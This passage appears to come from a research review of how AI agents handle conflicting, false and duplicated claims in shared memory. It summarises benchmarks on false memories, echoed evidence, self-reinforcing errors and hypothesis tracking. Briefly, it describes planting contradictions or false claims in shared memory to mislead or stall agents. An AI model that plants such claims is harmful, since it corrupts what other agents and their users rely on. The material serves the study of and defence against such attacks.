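| Keep every value, abstain when unsure | 80% | 100% |

Keeping every value and allowing abstention each added 20 percentage points. StateFuse, the plain list and the raw log scored the same, although the raw log did not mark conflicts. The gain therefore came from keeping the competing values and allowing abstention, rather than from StateFuse's format. Volkov and colleagues are similarly modest, claiming that StateFuse makes conflicts easier to see and corrections easier to audit.

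Someone could also plant a contradiction to make a cautious agent abstain. StateFuse can reject claims that lack a valid signature, but a trusted participant could still submit false claims.

### A false memory with no competition

Overwriting is more dangerous when it removes the true value. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when only a false value remains. Teams of six agents read sources about invented facts, some of them false, and wrote claims to a shared memory. Another copy of the same model then answered questions using only that memory. The researchers repeated this with Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

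When the memory held one false belief and no true one, the models repeated it in 97% to 99% of answers. They had no other information, so this was not a reasoning mistake. They always abstained when the memory was empty.

When the memory also held a true belief, only 15% of 160 answers gave the false value alone, and another 29% gave both values. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false value in 16% of its answers and Qwen in 60%. The true belief helped less as false beliefs accumulated. With three or more false beliefs beside one true one, 42% of answers gave only a false value.

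All the cases with a competing truth came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source confirmed the truth two rounds after the conflict began. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the quality of that evidence, not just from having two values to compare.

### Copies that look like agreement

Several matching claims in a shared memory may come from one source, because agents read a claim and write it back in their own words. Li and colleagues tested this by stopping agents from reading the memory. Agents running on Claude then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but still made about 0.5 false claims per run. Reading the memory had mostly increased agreement rather than errors.

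*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mistake such repetition for independent support. It connected each invented claim to its evidence through a network of notes, such as an experiment's result, a table entry and a written conclusion. A model saw either one path to one study, five paths to the same study, or five paths to five studies. The evidence was worded identically in both five-path versions. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the claim.

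| Model | One path, one study | Five paths, one study | Five paths, five studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Repeating a study should not change the probability a model assigns, and new studies should raise it. Qwen3-4B's probability instead rose 7.5 points with repetition and almost no further with four additional studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became slightly less confident after repetition and more confident with separate studies. Qwen3-8B also reported five sources when there was only one, so a model can miscount its sources without becoming more confident.

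In another test, the models worked as agents and chose which notes to read, with a limit of six steps. Adding copies of the supporting evidence made all four models spend a larger share of their steps on sources they had already seen. The increase ranged from 6 to 39 percentage points.

Recording where evidence came from did not improve Qwen3-4B's accuracy. The model judged the balance of evidence correctly in 43% of cases without source identifiers and in about 42% with them, whether or not it was also told to count separate sources. Merging duplicate evidence before the agent started raised accuracy to 83%. Training the model to avoid repetition raised it to 87%, but the trained agent found 80% of the available sources, compared with 96% after merging.

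Neither remedy improved accuracy on real scientific claims. The trained agent repeated itself less but was 3.6 points less accurate than the original model. The paper's comparisons also imply that merging made the original model about 17 points less accurate. Each test case had only one source document, so neither method could improve accuracy by finding more sources.

Merging also requires a program to recognise copies. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, rules that merged nearly identical text blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim but accepted most reworded copies. They also accepted only 5% to 13% of true claims.

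Another rule accepted claims only from official types of source. It kept false answers to 6–9% overall, but the rate rose to 70% when a reworded false claim carried an official label. Even a rule given complete and accurate information about which sources had copied each other accepted 95% of false claims that had apparently independent support, since two independent reports can both be wrong.

### When there is no single answer

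Sometimes neither side of a conflict is wrong. Yang and colleagues built 541 cases in which a user's preference depends on the situation, a habit keeps stopping and restarting, or two sources disagree and it is unclear which has authority. In one case, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim, and the memory contains a written policy and an unverified verbal exception.

The researchers gave five models all of the relevant memories. Two other models graded the responses, giving up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. The best model averaged less than 15 out of 20, and every model scored lowest on asking for missing information.

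For habits that stopped and restarted, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but less than 0.7 for asking. They could describe the user's history accurately and still recommend a fixed routine as if the habit would now last, so a visible conflict doesn't guarantee a suitable response. Storing more information can also make the conflict harder to use. In a test with 60 of the cases, adding six memories on the same subject but irrelevant to the conflict lowered the average total score from 13.3 to 12.6.

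Simple rules did not work well. Choosing the most common preference, for instance, produced a tie in 28% of the cases where the researchers applied it. They proposed a method in which the model first picks one of six actions and then writes its response. It can answer, give a conditional answer, ask a question, verify something, postpone the decision, or suggest a trial that the user can easily reverse. With this method, three models chose actions that better matched the evidence, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score barely changed.

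The scoring can't show whether this method causes needless caution, because none of the cases has a single answer. A fair test would also include conflicts that the evidence settles, like most of those in the StateFuse benchmark.

### Outdated records and self-made errors

A memory that keeps everything will also contain outdated facts. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) describes an agent that drops outdated rules. The agent halves its confidence in a rule after a failure, restores some of it after a success, and abandons the rule after two failures. It also tracks how reliable each source has been. The paper reports a 55-point advantage in recovering after the environment changed. When the researcher gave the agent deliberately false background knowledge, it eventually succeeded on all the logistics tasks but recovered only partly in another domain.

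PRECEPT resolves conflicts instead of keeping them open, so it can adapt quickly. But if two failures happen by chance, the agent gives up a good rule. Keeping the old rule with its record of successes and failures would make that mistake easier to correct.

An agent can also fill its memory with its own errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a memory store that an agent can add to but not delete from. The store began with ten records of a number for an invented company, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the number and stored its answer.

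Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones and 8 in between. The agent had written most of the records after reading earlier ones, so they were not independent. Copying a large majority, which would be sensible with independent records, was therefore the same kind of mistake as double updating. Models copied falsehoods less often when the falsehoods contradicted real facts the models had learned well.

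The researchers tried several remedies. One accepted a new answer only if it agreed with the existing records. This blocked corrections once most records were false, and every model's store ended up about 99% false. Labeling records by source did not help either, because the agent's own records were no less accurate than the ones it read.

Adding verified answers helped, especially early on. Without them, 47% of runs ended mostly false. With the same number of verified answers, the rate was 20% when they were added early, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 40% when they were added late. A true record makes up one eleventh of the store if added at the start, but only one of 160 records if added at the end. These rates come from 15 runs each. In the larger experiment, the rate without verified answers was 79%, but the three schedules ranked in the same order.

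### Recording hypotheses as well as facts

An agent can keep contradictory facts without knowing which of its hypotheses to revise. Ríos-García and colleagues found in agents' traces that the agents ignored evidence and rarely revised their hypotheses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes a remedy, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools for recording hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one.

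For every hypothesis, the system stores a statement, a prediction to test, the agent's confidence and a permanent log of changes. An agent can change its confidence only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" at 80% confidence or more, and "refuted" at 20% or less. An agent that can't test a hypothesis further can set it aside with a reason.

The researchers compared an agent using these tools with a planning agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same materials simulation software. Each did three runs on a question about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83% were tests and none were explicit belief updates, while the other agent regularly recorded changes in confidence after new evidence.

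Part of that difference follows from the setup. The analysis counted a belief update whenever the agent used the evidence tool to change its confidence, and the planning agent had no such tool. The agent with the protocol also received a special prompt about handling hypotheses. The experiment did not test the tools and the prompt separately, or compare how accurate the two agents' conclusions were. It therefore shows that the protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to trace, but doesn't establish whether the reasoning improves.

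The agent also chooses its own confidence levels and decides whether its evidence is trustworthy. If it judges a result untrustworthy, the result stays in the log but does not affect the agent's confidence, so an agent could still dismiss only the results that contradict its hypotheses. Across three research questions, every hypothesis that started above 70% confidence ended up supported. The agent may have judged those hypotheses well, or it may not have tested them severely enough. An outside reviewer can at least use the log to investigate.

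*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that stores claims for and against each causal relationship. The agent gives each claim a weight based on the model's confidence, then scores the relationship by subtracting the total opposing weight from the total supporting weight. Equal evidence on both sides therefore produces the same score as no evidence, although the individual claims remain in the store. When the agent searches its network of causes, it follows only relationships with a positive score, so it can skip one that has strong evidence on both sides.

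CauProphet's predicted rankings of stock returns had a 25% higher correlation with the actual rankings than those of an agent with ordinary text notes. But CauProphet also has tools for comparing explanations and suggesting what to investigate, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the record and how much from the tools.

EvoSCM, a system by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, comes closer to separating them. It stores several competing causal models, each with a diagram of what affects what, possible hidden causes, and equations that predict the results of experiments. Each round has five steps:

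1. The agent looks for an experiment on which the models disagree most.
2. It records each model's prediction before running the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and writes correction rules. Unlike a nogood, a correction rule describes a pattern that the revised model must explain.
4. It makes the smallest change that satisfies these rules.
5. It checks the revised model against all earlier experiments and discards it if it contradicts them.

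In tests on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, EvoSCM using GPT-5.5 solved 56% of them on the first attempt, compared with 7% for an ordinary agent. It also ran fewer experiments (1,685 compared with 2,206), so extra data do not explain the improvement. The next table shows how well different versions explained the laws.

| Version | Explanation score |
| --- | --- |
| Full EvoSCM with six competing models | 75% |
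| Free rewriting of the models instead of targeted changes | 71% |
| Only one model at a time | 63% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47% |
| Ordinary agent | 52% |

The explicit record seems to have helped mainly because the agent could use it to choose its next experiment. When experiments were chosen at random, EvoSCM did no better than the ordinary agent, even though it still stored competing models and their predictions. Choosing experiments also worked poorly when the hypotheses were written in ordinary text, perhaps because it is harder to calculate where vague hypotheses disagree.

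Keeping six models instead of one raised the score by 12 points. This is the most direct evidence here that preserving rival hypotheses helps, though some of the gain may come from better choices of experiment, because an agent with only one model has no disagreement between models to guide it. All the tests used simulations. In a real laboratory, checking every revision against all earlier results could make the agent reject a correct model because of one faulty measurement.
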